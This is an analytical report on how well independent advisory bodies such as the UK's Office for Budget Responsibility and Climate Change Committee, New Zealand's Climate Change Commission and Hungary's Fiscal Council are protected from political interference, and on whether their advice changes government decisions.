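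The government's case has some merit. Officials argued in the Ministry for the Environment's *Government announces a series of changes to NZ’s climate change law* that experts should inform the Commission's advice and ministers should weigh public opinion, so the two need not always consult the same people. The Commission would still propose emissions budgets and report on progress, but without the duty to advise on plans, it would comment on most policies only after ministers had chosen them. Academics said in the University of Waikato's *The government’s dismantling of climate laws breaks years of cross-party agreement* that the changes ran counter to the Act's purpose of holding governments to account. A former commissioner called them "worrying" in RNZ's *Decision to end some climate policy consultation 'worrying', former climate commissioner says* (2025).

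The Commission had less success with its advice to toughen the 2050 targets. It wanted net-negative emissions of carbon dioxide and other long-lived gases, among other changes, which would mean removing more of these gases than the country emits. On 4 December 2025 the government rejected all its recommendations to strengthen the targets, as RNZ (2025) reported. Ministers had announced before this formal reply that they would weaken the methane target from a cut of 24–47% by 2050 to one of 14–24%. The new methane target became law on 15 December, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Climate Change Response (2050 Target and Other Matters) Amendment Bill* (2026).

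That Act changed the target against which the Commission judges ministers but did not change the Commission itself. Even so, the Commission's assessment in July 2026, a week after the second bill arrived in Parliament, was unfavourable. Reuters' *New Zealand climate goals at risk as emissions progress stalls, report says* (2026) reports the Commission's findings that progress had stalled in 2024 and that the pace of emissions cuts would have to more than double over the next few years. The Commission also judged the country at high risk of missing its second and third emissions budgets.

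Ministers still took some notice of the Commission. They had planned to set the limits for the country's emissions trading scheme every two years instead of annually, but dropped the idea in August 2026 after feedback from the Commission and others.

### The Commission after the 2026 election

The bill had probably not become law by the general election of November 2026. It was waiting for its first reading in mid-July, and the law firm Russell McVeagh's briefing *Climate Change Response Amendment Bill introduced* noted that Parliament was due to rise on 24 September. Unfinished bills lapse when a New Zealand Parliament ends, although the next one can revive them. News Wire's *Opportunity says the status quo on climate would meet its coalition bottom* (2026) reported that the outgoing government had already removed some of the Commission's advice and consultation requirements, but the ministry's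 account presents these changes as proposals in the bill.

The final election result left the governing coalition one seat short of a majority. Its largest party, National, supports keeping the Commission. One of its partners, ACT, wants to abolish the Commission and have a ministry assess progress instead. The other, New Zealand First, has no specific policy on the Commission, though its deputy leader has criticised the Commission's advice.

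All three need the centrist Opportunity party, which has made protecting the Commission a condition of its support. The parties were still negotiating on 1 December (Chapman, 2026, *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations*). Opportunity's leader, Qiulae Wong, has said that preserving the status quo would largely satisfy the party's climate demands. That would probably rule out abolishing the Commission. It is less clear whether Wong would count the weaker duties in the lapsed bill as a breach of the status quo, and a coalition agreement that only promised to keep the Commission would not settle this.

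### Hungary keeps the name and removes the staff

Hungary's Fiscal Council had a stronger start than many climate councils. Parliament created it by law in 2008, during the financial crisis, to publish forecasts and estimate the cost of new legislation. George Kopits, a former International Monetary Fund official, chaired the three-member council. Members served nine-year terms, long enough to outlast more than one government, and had about thirty staff.

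In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its allies won two-thirds of the seats in Parliament. That autumn the council criticised the draft 2011 budget for its optimistic assumptions and lack of transparency. Before the end of the year, Parliament cut off the money for the council's staff and changed the law on its membership. From 2011 the council consisted of the governor of the central bank, the head of the state audit office and a chair chosen by the country's president. The first chair under the new rules had been finance minister in Orbán's first government.

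Hungary's new constitution, which took effect in 2012, then gave the council a veto that the OBR has never had. While public debt was above half of GDP, Parliament could not pass a budget unless the council agreed that it complied with the debt rule. But the council had lost the analysts who could have produced an independent forecast to justify a refusal, and two of its three members already ran other institutions.

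The timing suggests retaliation but does not prove it, because Fidesz was rewriting the rules for many public institutions at the time. Hungary still had a fiscal council with a legal basis and formal powers, so anyone checking only for those would have missed what had happened. A better check is whether the council could still publish its own figures.

### How many votes stand behind an Act

How well an Act protects an adviser depends on who controls the legislature. Australian governments rarely have a majority in the Senate, which is elected by proportional representation. New Zealand has a single chamber, but its voting system usually forces parties into coalitions, which is why Opportunity can now bargain over the Commission. Hungary also had a single chamber, and in 2010 one political alliance could change any law, including the constitution.

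The UK falls between Australia and Hungary in how easily a government could abolish an adviser. A government usually has a majority in the Commons, and the House of Lords can normally delay a bill for only about a year. Establishing an extreme-risk adviser by Act could therefore delay its abolition but not prevent it. The Conservatives have already promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. Cutting an adviser's funding is easier than abolishing it, because ministers can reduce its grant as part of a much larger budget that few MPs would vote down over one small body.

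An advisory body that barely survives can still be useful. When Australia's government changed in 2022, the Climate Change Authority already had a founding Act, members and a small staff, so Labor could immediately give it new duties and more money. A government that wanted to bring back the NIC's independent assessment would have to create a new body to produce it.

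## Which rules on appointment, tenure and money protect an adviser?

Australia's climate adviser lost most of its staff even though its founding Act stayed in force. A government that cannot abolish an adviser can still weaken it by choosing a loyalist to run it, leaving a post empty, dismissing a member, cutting its budget, withholding data or changing its remit. UK law protects the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) against several of these better than it protects the Climate Change Committee (CCC), but both depend on ministers for money.

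### Choosing a loyalist

In 2025 the Trump administration gutted the office that produces the National Climate Assessment, the main US government report on the effects of global warming. The following July it re-formed the office under a critic of climate science (Waldman, *The administration has a new climate change office*, 2026). Congress requires the assessment by law, but the administration could still choose who would run it. The senior Democrat on the House science committee, who had no vote on the appointment, called for the new head to be removed (House Committee on Science, Space and Technology, *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Removal of Wielicki as Leader of Climate Research*, 2026).

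The British chancellor chooses the chair and the two other members of the OBR's Budget Responsibility Committee, but Schedule 1 of the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* requires the Treasury Committee's consent to each appointment. MPs on the Treasury Committee question each nominee in public about professional competence and personal independence. The OBR nominates its own non-executive members, so the chancellor has little room to pick allies for those posts either.

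The Treasury Committee recalled in September 2026 that George Osborne included the veto because he wanted "absolutely no doubt that this is an independent body". It added that the same argument might apply to other independent bodies whose chairs the government appoints. Lord Tyrie, a former chair of the committee, said in Parallel Parliament's *Autumn Budget 2025 Debate* (2025) that no other senior government appointment in the UK is subject to one, although such vetoes are common in the United States.

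The veto protects the adviser only to the extent that the MPs who hold it act independently of the government. In September 2026 seven of the committee's 11 members were Labour MPs, so a Labour chancellor could have won approval for a weak candidate if those seven had voted on party lines. The committee is not known to have refused any nominee for chair. This may be because chancellors nominate only people they expect MPs to accept, which is how a veto should work, or because MPs are too easily satisfied.

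Under Schedule 1 of the *Climate Change Act 2008*, the UK and devolved governments jointly appoint the CCC's chair and five to eight other members, and MPs cannot veto their choices. The governments must consider whether the committee as a whole has expertise in nine fields, from climate science to business competitiveness. Joint appointment offers some protection, because a UK minister who wanted a loyalist would need the agreement of the governments in Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast, which other parties often run.

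### Leaving a post empty

The Treasury Committee can reject the chancellor's candidate for chair of the OBR, but it cannot propose its own. After Richard Hughes resigned as chair on 1 December 2025, the Treasury took more than six months to nominate Jonathan Haskel, a former member of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee.

MPs had previously asked for nominations at least four and a half months before a member leaves, so that the chancellor would have time to find someone else if they rejected the nominee. A sudden resignation made that timetable impossible, but the Treasury still waited almost three months to advertise the job. It then gave the Treasury Committee about three weeks' notice of the hearing, which took place on 15 July 2026. MPs consented the next day, but complained about the Treasury's "leisurely approach" and warned that a future committee could ignore any request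 to hurry.

The delay weakened the veto. The Treasury has to give the OBR ten weeks' notice of a Budget, which meant mid-August for the Budget of 28 October. If MPs had rejected Haskel, the Treasury would have had about a month to find another candidate and hold a hearing during the summer recess. At a Treasury Committee hearing in June, the Labour MP John Grady asked the Treasury minister Torsten Bell whether there was a contingency plan for a refusal, but Bell did not describe one.

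Bell's explanation was that no OBR chair had resigned before and the Treasury wanted the best possible candidate. That may well be true, and nothing suggests that ministers were trying to weaken the OBR, but a government that did want to could give the same explanation. Haskel was in post by the October Budget (Alencar, 2026, *Healey faces ‘£11bn hole’ as growth slashed and inflation to rise*).

The OBR kept working in the meantime because its founding Act says that a vacancy does not invalidate anything it does. The two remaining members, David Miles and Tom Josephs, produced the March forecasts. Grady objected that the Act also says the OBR "is to consist of" a chair and other members, so Parliament cannot have intended a long vacancy. The clause is still sensible, since without it anyone could challenge a forecast because a post was vacant, but it also gives ministers less reason to fill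 vacancies quickly.

The CCC went without a permanent chair for much longer. Lord Deben left in 2023, and the climate scientist Piers Forster served as interim chair until Nigel Topping's appointment in July 2025. Saxton Bampfylde's *Climate Change Committee*, a recruitment notice for new members, lists the arrival of a permanent chair among the reasons to apply.

The CCC published its advice on the Seventh Carbon Budget under Forster, so the vacancy did not stop its most important work. But an interim chair who wants the permanent job has a reason not to annoy the ministers who will fill it, though there is no evidence that this affected Forster's advice. Joint appointment may also make vacancies last longer, because four governments have to agree. A new Act could set a deadline for nominations and let the adviser's members choose an acting chair if ministers missed it.

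### Dismissing a member

The chancellor can dismiss an OBR member only on grounds listed in the Act. These include more than three months' absence without permission, bankruptcy, misconduct and being "unable, unfit or unwilling" to do the job. The chancellor also needs the Treasury Committee's consent to dismiss the chair or either of the other two members responsible for the forecast. A chancellor who disliked a forecast would therefore have to persuade MPs that its author was unfit. These three members serve five-year terms and nobody can serve more than two, so the chancellor cannot use the prospect of reappointment to influence a member in a second term.

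The Climate Change Act is looser. It does not fix the length of a member's term or limit the number of terms, so a CCC member may always be hoping for reappointment. The four governments can remove a member who is unable or unfit "in the opinion of the national authorities", wording that would make a dismissal difficult to challenge in court. The main protection is that all four governments must agree to the dismissal.

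No UK government is known to have dismissed a member of either body, but the US president's removal of members of the privacy oversight board shows that the risk is real. Hughes's resignation from the OBR exposed a different gap, because the committee can veto a dismissal but not a resignation, which takes only a letter to the chancellor. MPs had approved his second term in May 2025, seven months before he resigned over the leaked forecast. He left after a real failure at the OBR, but ministers could also criticise a blameless chair until that person resigned, and MPs would have no dismissal to veto.

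### Cutting the budget

Neither adviser has a legal right to a particular amount of money. The OBR's founding Act allows the Treasury to pay it whatever the Treasury "considers appropriate". The OBR's financial protection comes mainly from a framework document (HM Treasury, 2019), which has no legal force. The document gives the OBR a multi-year budget and a separate line in the Treasury's spending request to Parliament. The OBR can also send Parliament its own memorandum, so MPs could see a cut and read the OBR's view of it.

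In practice the protection has been weaker. A review by HM Treasury (2015) recommended that the OBR always know its budget at least three years ahead. In March 2018 the Treasury committed money for only two years and gave an indicative figure for the third, because its own settlement covered only those two years. The core budget was to rise from £2.72 million in 2018/19 to £2.78 million in 2020/21, about 1% a year and less than inflation. The Treasury can also reopen the OBR's budget whenever it reviews its own, so the OBR's budget is most at risk when the whole government is cutting spending.

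In December 2025 a minister told MPs that the OBR's budget had risen by 45% since 2021–22, according to Westminster Brief's *OBR*.

The CCC had an average budget of about £3.7 million a year and 30 staff in 2018, according to *The role and influence of the UK's Committee on Climate Change* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2018). It had more money than the OBR at the time, but its funding was less secure because it had no budgetary independence. The brief warned that recent cuts and ministers' delays in approving new members could put its work programme at risk. The CCC now has around 60 staff, so its funding has almost certainly grown too. Ministers chose to pay for that growth and could reverse it without amending the Climate Change Act.

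### Withholding data

The OBR has a legal right to the government information it reasonably requires, but it has to know what to ask for. In October 2024 it reported that the Treasury had not told it about £9.5 billion of pressures on departments' budgets while the OBR was preparing its March 2024 forecast. The right of access did not prevent this omission, although it gave the OBR firm grounds for complaint. Bell told the Treasury Committee that the process for forecasting departmental spending had since changed.

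The CCC is in a weaker position than the OBR. Schedule 1 of the *Climate Change Act 2008* obliges it to give ministers information about its work on request, but gives it no matching right to the government's information. The CCC had to assess the 2023 carbon plan without the official analysis of the risks to each policy. A new adviser would need the OBR's right of access. Ideally, departments would also have a duty to volunteer important information, though officials could still argue about what counts as important.

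### Changing the remit

An adviser's remit is safest in an Act, but ministers can still amend it if they have the votes, as New Zealand's government tried to do. The OBR's duties are partly in its Charter, which is easier to change, and the Treasury revised it to end the requirement for a full survey of fiscal risks every two years. Environmental groups warned that the CCC's independence was at risk after it appeared on a list of public bodies whose structure ministers might alter, according to BusinessGreen's *'Bonfire of the quangos' threatens climate change committee*.

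Extra duties can also weaken an adviser. The 2015 review by HM Treasury advised against asking the OBR to cost opposition parties' policies or analyse child poverty, because politically controversial work could damage its credibility and distract it from forecasting. Bell gave a similar warning in 2026, saying that a party might enter government after spending an election campaign calling the OBR "a bunch of liars". The Treasury had an interest in keeping the OBR's remit narrow, but its concern is still valid. An extreme-risk adviser that also had to comment on every flood and cyberattack could easily have too little time to study pandemics.

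### The OECD's principles

The closest thing to a common standard is a set of 22 principles for independent fiscal institutions, adopted in 2014 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The principles fall under nine headings: local ownership, independence, mandate, resources, relations with the legislature, access to information, transparency, communications and external evaluation. They are not binding, but they are a useful test for the CCC even though it advises on climate, because most of them could apply to an adviser on any subject.

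| Principle | OBR | CCC |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders chosen on merit, with terms and grounds for dismissal in law | Met | Partly met: the law lists grounds for removal but sets no fixed term |
| Control over staff | Largely met: recruits its own staff, but the Treasury approves the overall pay deal | Partly met: employs its own staff, but ministers approve the chief executive |
| Mandate in law and freedom to choose its work | Largely met: some duties are only in the Charter | Largely met: ministers can direct its work but not its conclusions |
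| Secure resources that match the mandate | Partly met: multi-year budget without a legal guarantee | Weak: no budgetary independence |
| Accountability to the legislature | Met | Met |
| Legal right to information | Met | Weak: no matching right in Schedule 1 |
| Regular external evaluation | Met: required by law | Not required by Schedule 1 |

The OBR does worse on these scores than in the government's own assessment. In the 2015 review, the Treasury concluded that the OBR's legislation met all the OECD's principles, but it was judging legislation it had sponsored. Its verdict is defensible because the OECD treats multi-year funding as helpful rather than essential, but meeting the principles does not make the OBR's funding secure.

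### When the adviser is wrong

Rules that stop ministers from dismissing an adviser for honest advice also make it difficult to remove one who is mistaken. According to Bell, the OBR was slightly more optimistic about productivity than most forecasters in the last years of the Conservative government, and it did not lower its forecast substantially until November 2025. A poor forecast is not among the listed grounds for dismissing a member, and it should not be, because chancellors would then find fault with every gloomy one. But a chair can serve for ten years and could defend a wrong assumption for that long.

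The usual remedy is an external review, which can criticise an adviser's methods without threatening anyone's job. At least once every five years, the OBR's non-executive members must appoint an outside expert or organisation to examine a selection of its reports. The OBR must publish the review and lay it before Parliament. Kevin Page, Canada's former parliamentary budget officer, led the first review in 2014 and found that the OBR had made a very successful start but faced challenges.

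The Treasury's review the following year built on Page's work. It recommended the regular report on fiscal risks and a formal government response, and the Treasury later adopted both. In this case the reviews expanded the OBR's work and strengthened its claim to an answer from ministers.

Reviewers can be biased. The OBR's non-executive members choose the reviewer and decide which reports the review covers, and a reviewer who has run a similar body abroad may be sympathetic to the OBR. The Treasury has an incentive to be critical, because the OBR judges its plans. Using both kinds of review makes either bias easier to notice, provided that the sponsor department cannot use its review to dictate the adviser's conclusions.

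An adviser on extreme risks would need such reviews more than the OBR does. Economists can compare a forecast with the actual figures within a year or two, and the OBR publishes that comparison itself. If an adviser had assumed, as British planners did, that the next pandemic would be influenza, no annual figures would have exposed the mistake, and outside reviewers would have had to question the assumption before the virus arrived.

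## Does independent advice change government decisions?

A government that follows its adviser's recommendation might have done the same without the advice. Ministers who create an adviser usually care about the problem already. The Climate Change Act came out of a broad political consensus, so some of the policies that followed would probably have happened without the CCC.

An adviser can also get its recommendations accepted by anticipating what ministers want. Dudley's interviewees said that CCC staff met officials before publishing their progress reports, found out which recommendations might be acceptable and considered rewording others. One interviewee from the CCC said a top official in Downing Street could tell its chief executive, "Don't go too far, old boy". If the CCC softened its advice in response, its acceptance rate would rise without outsiders knowing why.

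An adviser can also influence ministers privately. A minister may drop a bad policy because the CCC would criticise it, leaving no public record of the CCC's influence.

Outside events also affect whether ministers accept advice. Ministers accepted three old CCC recommendations on farm emissions and tree planting after the Brexit referendum, because leaving the European Union forced them to write a new agricultural policy. Another CCC interviewee thought that without Brexit the committee would probably still be repeating the recommendations.

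Researchers have mostly measured things that are easier to observe than a changed decision.

| What researchers measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions in Parliament | Politicians use the advice in arguments | Speakers may cite only what supports their existing view |
| Written acceptance | Ministers commit themselves on paper | They may have planned the policy already, or may never carry it out |
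| Interviews | How advice moved through government | People forget, and may exaggerate or play down the adviser's role |
| Forecast errors | The government has better information | A better forecast may not lead to a better budget |
| Decisions, compared with a similar case without the advice | Advice changed policy | Similar cases are hard to find |

Few studies examine whether independent advice changes policy outcomes. ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses*, a review of research on climate advisers, described them as strong assets but called for more evidence on whether they help governments deliver their climate objectives.

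### Counting mentions in Parliament

In a 2018 London School of Economics report, Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan counted 856 mentions of the CCC and its adaptation committee in parliamentary debates between December 2008 and May 2018, 484 in the Commons and 372 in the Lords. From 2010 to 2017, politicians mentioned the CCC almost five times as often as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

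The count leaves out select committee hearings, where MPs question the CCC and ministers most closely. It includes speeches by Lord Deben, who sat in the Lords while he chaired the CCC and accounted for 5.8% of all mentions. The report disclosed that Fankhauser had also been a member of the CCC.

Mentions of the CCC rose from about 55 in 2010 to well over 100 in both 2015 and 2016, then fell in 2017. Politicians were also talking less about climate change by then, possibly because of Brexit. CCC mentions rose as a proportion of all mentions of climate change, from about 7% in 2010 to 13% in 2017.

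Labour MPs made 287 of the mentions of the CCC in the Commons (59%) and Conservatives made 118 (24%). Conservatives mentioned it about half as often as their share of seats would suggest. But Labour was in opposition for most of the period, so the difference could reflect the party's interest in climate policy, the opposition's interest in criticising the government, or both. Ministers may also have less need to cite the CCC because civil servants supply them with evidence. No Prime Minister mentioned the CCC.

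For three sets of debates, Averchenkova and colleagues also recorded whether speakers who cited the CCC supported or criticised it, supported or criticised the government, and wanted more action or less. They counted neutral references as supportive, which makes support for the CCC look somewhat stronger than it was.

In the debates on the first five carbon budgets, speakers criticised the CCC in fewer than 13% of their references to it. When these references took a position on the government, about two-thirds were critical, and whenever they included a direct call for action, it was for more action. Nine speakers in the Lords criticised the CCC's work in 2009, but by 2016 nobody in either House did.

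The debates on the Energy Bill of 2015–16 show that support for the CCC in Parliament can reveal little about its effect on decisions. No reference to the CCC was hostile, and all but two were made in support of more ambitious climate policy. Yet a proposal for ministers to seek the CCC's advice on targets for cutting emissions from energy failed. Speakers also quoted the CCC when they attacked the government for withdrawing support for carbon capture and storage, but ministers had already made that decision.

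Advice on flooding looks more successful. After the severe floods of 2013–14 and 2015–16, MPs and peers quoted the adaptation committee's analysis of past underinvestment in defences, and the government eventually agreed to spend more. The analysis gave critics good evidence, but the floods would have put ministers under heavy pressure to spend more anyway.

*The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021), the journal version of this research, concluded that the CCC worked mainly as a "knowledge broker", a source of information that politicians trust. At times it was also a "policy entrepreneur", promoting its own ideas. The paper found little evidence that the CCC was merely a "legitimiser", which gives ministers a justification for decisions they have already made. This reasonably describes the public debate up to 2018,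 but ministers could also have used the CCC's advice to justify decisions in private, where a search of speeches would not find it.

### The same evidence, used by both sides

Party agreement on climate policy has since weakened. *From stealth to pragmatism* (2025), a study of British politicians' views, found that most MPs strongly supported climate action in general terms but worried about its pace, its effect on people's lives and growing polarisation. Some spoke of "pragmatism" to protect the remaining consensus, while others used the term to defend fossil fuel companies.

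Averchenkova, Machani and Pabreja (2026), in *Democratic Innovations for Climate Transitions*, repeated the earlier analysis for debates on net zero between March 2023 and March 2025. They again found that the CCC acted as a knowledge broker and sometimes as a policy entrepreneur, but this time also as a legitimiser. Government members mostly used its evidence to support investment in fossil fuels and justify reversing climate policies, while opposition members used it to point out gaps in delivery and demand more action.

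Most speakers still treated the CCC's analysis as authoritative, although some now challenged it. The number of mentions is therefore a poor measure of influence, because a minister who quotes one sentence from the CCC to justify weakening a policy counts as much as an MP who quotes its whole argument against doing so. Averchenkova and colleagues concluded that governments can and do interpret the CCC's findings selectively or misrepresent them.

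The Conservatives governed for about two-thirds of that period, but Labour ministers have also found the CCC useful. In July 2025 an MP asked what the committee's latest progress report meant for government policy. According to Hansard's *Climate Change Committee Report* (2025), the minister Kerry McCarthy replied that the progress report showed the government's progress in overturning "the terrible legacy of the Conservatives". McCarthy used the report to praise the government and attack its opponents, and gave no sign that it would change any policy.

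A larger study by Averchenkova and Machani (2026) covers 2019 to 2025, including Brexit, Covid-19 and the rise in the cost of living. It draws on more than 1,700 parliamentary contributions, about twice the number of mentions in the first study, which covered a longer period. Even if the two counts are comparable, the increase could mean that politicians rely on the CCC more or that they argue about it more.

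### What officials and CCC staff remember

Interviews give more direct evidence of how decisions are made because they cover what happened in private. Dudley interviewed CCC staff and 13 officials who had helped write the government's replies, and the two groups did not always agree.

One official said the CCC's recommendations had little or no direct effect on how ambitious the government's climate policy was. Another said the government's replies reflected what ministers had already decided, and that the recommendations "weren't a trigger for new policy development". If this is right, even a count of the recommendations accepted in writing would overstate the CCC's direct influence, because the government was going to do some of those things anyway.

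The best-known example of the CCC's influence on policy is the 2013 electricity market reform. The CCC had called for it in 2009, and in a 2018 report Averchenkova and colleagues described the CCC as "instrumental in bringing about" the reform. An official told Dudley it would be "an overreach" to call the CCC instrumental in the policy's design, though it had helped make the general case for renewables. Another official said the government would have reformed the market anyway, because the energy regulator and National Grid supported the change. Ministers also had legal targets to meet under the Climate Change Act and a European directive on renewable energy.

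Officials may want to credit their own ministers, but a CCC interviewee mostly agreed with them and called the committee "one influence" among others. The CCC probably made the reform easier or quicker, but there is little evidence that the reform would not have happened without it.

The interviews also suggest that an adviser can change a government's decision without changing the responsible minister's mind. Several officials said they had used CCC recommendations when asking the Treasury for money. According to a CCC interviewee, one minister told Lord Deben it was "really helpful" to be told to do something, because the minister could then say to the Treasury that the CCC considered it necessary for meeting the legal targets. CCC staff and officials sometimes discussed which recommendations would help the officials in these arguments.

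In the parliamentary studies' terms, this minister was using the CCC as a legitimiser. That label may understate the CCC's influence, because if the Treasury pays for something it would otherwise have refused, the advice has changed what the government does.

Emissions from international flights and shipping are a more convincing case than the electricity market, because the government had previously rejected part of the CCC's advice. In 2016 ministers set the Fifth Carbon Budget at the recommended level but did not include international shipping, as the CCC had advised them to. In 2019 and 2020 the CCC recommended including both aviation and shipping, and the government eventually agreed. Energy officials had used the recommendation in talks with the Treasury and the transport department. A CCC interviewee also credited the COP26 climate summit, because the UK was due to host it and did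 not want to be seen rejecting the advice. The summit may have mattered more than the CCC's analysis, but ministers would not have faced that embarrassment if the CCC had not published a recommendation.

In another case of resistance within government, the Treasury was among those who opposed the CCC's recommendations for the Fourth Carbon Budget in 2011. The budget still became law at the recommended level, subject to a later review. That review left it unchanged in 2014, after the CCC advised that there was no legal or economic basis for changing it. However, ministers never acted on a related recommendation to tighten the second and third budgets. Cases like these are better evidence that advice changes decisions than a high acceptance rate is, though other supporters of the budget may also have influenced the outcome.

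### Do fiscal councils change forecasts or budgets?

Fiscal councils such as the OBR are easier to study than climate advisers because more than 50 councils exist, they started in different years, and researchers can compare budget forecasts with actual results.

The OECD wrote the main international principles for independent fiscal institutions. Its presentation *Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2026) lists stronger budget balances, greater compliance with fiscal rules, lower borrowing costs and better forecasts among their benefits. But the studies it cites date from 2011 to 2018, and some of their findings were more cautious than the list suggests.

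On compliance with fiscal rules, the OECD cites *Independent Fiscal Councils* by Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, which used data the International Monetary Fund (IMF) collected in 2016. They found that councils were associated with more accurate and "possibly less optimistic" forecasts and with greater compliance, but called their evidence "tentative". Countries that already manage their finances carefully may be more likely to create a council, which would produce the same pattern even if the council had no effect.

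A newer study, *Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026), deals with this problem better. It applies a method called difference-in-differences to forecasts that governments in 55 European and Latin American countries published with their budgets between 1998 and 2019. Suppose one country creates a council in 2010 and a similar one does not. If forecast errors shrink equally in both, something else is probably responsible, such as a calmer world economy. If they shrink more in the country with the council, the extra improvement is the estimated effect. Because countries introduced councils in different years, the researchers could make this comparison many times.

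The research found that councils reduced errors in forecasts of economic growth and of government revenue and spending by amounts large enough to matter. Growth forecasts improved within two years, and revenue and spending forecasts after four to five years. The delay fits the idea that finance ministries become more careful once they know somebody will keep checking their work.

This is probably the best evidence that independent scrutiny changes what governments do, since in most countries the finance ministry still writes the forecast. It is not conclusive, because the comparison assumes that forecasts in both groups of countries would otherwise have changed in similar ways. A government that set up a council after a financial crisis may also have tightened its fiscal rules and hired better forecasters. Metz and colleagues got similar results with other methods, which makes it less likely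 that these other reforms explain the findings but does not rule it out.

More accurate forecasts also do not necessarily lead to more prudent budgets. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*, an IMF study (Alonso-Albarran, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), reports that fiscal councils have become more important in overseeing budgets, but that breaches of deficit and debt limits are still widespread and persistent. The study found that countries with stronger fiscal rules tended to be more fiscally disciplined, though this may simply be because disciplined governments are more willing to adopt strong rules.

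It is harder still to tell which features of a council matter. *Do institutional aspects shape the effectiveness of independent fiscal institutions?* scores councils in the European Union on seven features and tests whether the scores are related to compliance with the EU's fiscal rules. Its overall index is the sum of the seven scores, which can hide a fatal weakness. A council with strong legal powers but no analysts, like Hungary's after 2010, could still score fairly well.

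Access to information may be one feature that matters. *Fiscal forecast errors* (Merola and Pérez, 2013) compared deficit forecasts for 15 European countries made by national governments, the European Commission and the OECD between 1999 and 2007. The Commission and the OECD had no obvious reason to flatter national governments, but their forecasts had some of the same faults as the governments' forecasts. This was probably because they knew less than the finance ministries and absorbed political bias while trying to learn from the ministries' figures. The finding supports giving an adviser a legal right to information, although neither organisation is a national fiscal council.

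### Were the Treasury's forecasts worse than the OBR's?

The UK seems to offer a simple test, because the Treasury wrote the official forecasts until 2010 and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has written them since. Under the old system, the forecasts formally belonged to the chancellor, according to *Has the OBR experiment been worthwhile?* (Chote, 2024). Robert Chote, who chaired the OBR for ten years, argues that governments tend to borrow too much, partly because they mistake a temporary boom for a lasting improvement. A chancellor who controls the forecast can include that mistake in it.

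The Treasury began publishing five-year projections for the public finances in 1980, so there are about 30 years of them to compare with the OBR's. But comparing average errors would be unfair to one side or the other, because the Treasury did not foresee the 2008 financial crisis and the OBR did not foresee Covid-19 or the 2022 rise in energy prices. The OBR's record is also short, since 16 years contain only three non-overlapping five-year periods.

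Bias is a better test than accuracy, because any forecaster will miss a pandemic, but one whose errors nearly always favour the government may be under pressure. Researchers could compare each official forecast with what outside economists expected on the same date, to allow for unforeseen shocks. If the Treasury was usually more optimistic than the outside economists and the OBR was not, independence would be the most likely reason.

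The OBR would not do perfectly on this test, because it was too optimistic about productivity before November 2025. That is evidence that independence does not remove optimism. But it does not show that the Treasury would have done better, and a chancellor who needed money for a Budget might have kept the old productivity forecast for longer.

Publishing a forecast can also put pressure on ministers, whoever writes it. Chote recounts that in 1969 Sir Alec Cairncross, the government's chief economist, warned that an official forecast "becomes in the act of publication a plan". Critics can then blame the government for failing to prevent whatever the forecast predicts. The Treasury had been publishing forecasts for decades before 2010, so some of the influence attributed to the OBR may come from publication. The mini-budget of 2022 does not isolate the effect of an OBR forecast either.

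### What would settle the matter?

The most useful evidence would come from places where a duty to answer has started or stopped while other conditions stayed roughly the same. The UK has one such case. Ministers have had to answer the CCC's advice on cutting emissions since its first progress reports, but its advice on adaptation only since 2015. One CCC interviewee told Dudley that some officials had seen the adaptation committee as "just another body with an opinion", partly because of that delay.

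The adaptation committee made 81 recommendations before the duty began and 108 between then and 2020. Researchers could compare how many of each group the government had carried out three years later, then do the same for advice on cutting emissions, where the duty did not change. If action on adaptation improved more, the duty might be the reason. The result would still be uncertain, because the numbers are small and severe floods hit the UK in the first winter after the change.

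The European Union may soon provide a larger test, because its revised fiscal framework includes a comply-or-explain provision for national fiscal councils' assessments. Grevesmühl (2025), in *Independent Fiscal Institutions in the Revised Legal Framework State of Play*, found that in May 2024 some member states were much further ahead than others in meeting the new requirements as a whole, and that almost all had yet to fully meet some of the requirements. If countries adopt comply or explain in different years, researchers could use Metz and colleagues' method to test whether governments revise their budgets more often after criticism once the rule is in place. New Zealand could provide a test of weakening the duty if its new Parliament revives the bill that would give ministers more time to answer the Climate Change Commission.

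Researchers also need to know what ministers intended before they received the advice. A department could write down its provisional decision and leave a sealed copy with the National Audit Office, to be opened once the final decision is public. This would work only if the department did it early, because officials often hear what the CCC is likely to recommend before it publishes anything.

Parliament could go further and run an experiment. The CCC made 1,013 recommendations between 2021 and 2023, enough to divide at random. Ministers would have to give reasons for rejecting any recommendation in one half, while the ordinary duty to respond would apply to the other. Two years later, assessors who did not know which half a recommendation came from would check what the government had done. Ministers might cheat by moving staff and money towards the half where they had to justify rejections,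 so the assessors would also check whether progress on the other half had slowed.

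## Is it democratic to give unelected experts this role?

Independent advice seems to change some ministers' decisions, so it matters who the advisers are, yet voters can neither choose nor remove them. Critics on the right have attacked both the CCC and the OBR for this, while critics on the left have focused on the OBR.

### Value judgements in technical advice

Hewson (2021) made a detailed case against the CCC in *Hot Air*, a paper for the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs. One of her complaints was that experts settle moral questions in their calculations. An example is the discount rate, the annual percentage by which economists mark down future costs and benefits. At 1.4% a year, £100 of damage in 75 years' time counts as about £35 today. At 4% it counts as about £5, so a government using the lower rate could justify spending nearly seven times as much to prevent the same damage.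 The choice of rate depends partly on what people alive today owe to people not yet born, which climate science cannot settle.

On that point, Hewson was criticising the Stern Review of 2006, which preceded the CCC. Her evidence about the CCC concerns secrecy. In 2019 the CCC advised that reaching net zero by 2050 would cost 1–2% of GDP, and Parliament adopted the target that year. The CCC then resisted requests for the spreadsheets behind the figure until a tribunal ordered their release in August 2021. The tribunal found that only the CCC's own analysts had scrutinised them.

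The campaign group Net Zero Watch found in the spreadsheets an assumption that the price of a small electric car would fall from £26,000 to £11,000 between 2010 and 2050. It said actual prices in 2021 were typically about double the CCC's figures. The CCC stood by its assumption and may yet be right, but MPs had voted for a legal target without any means of checking the estimate.

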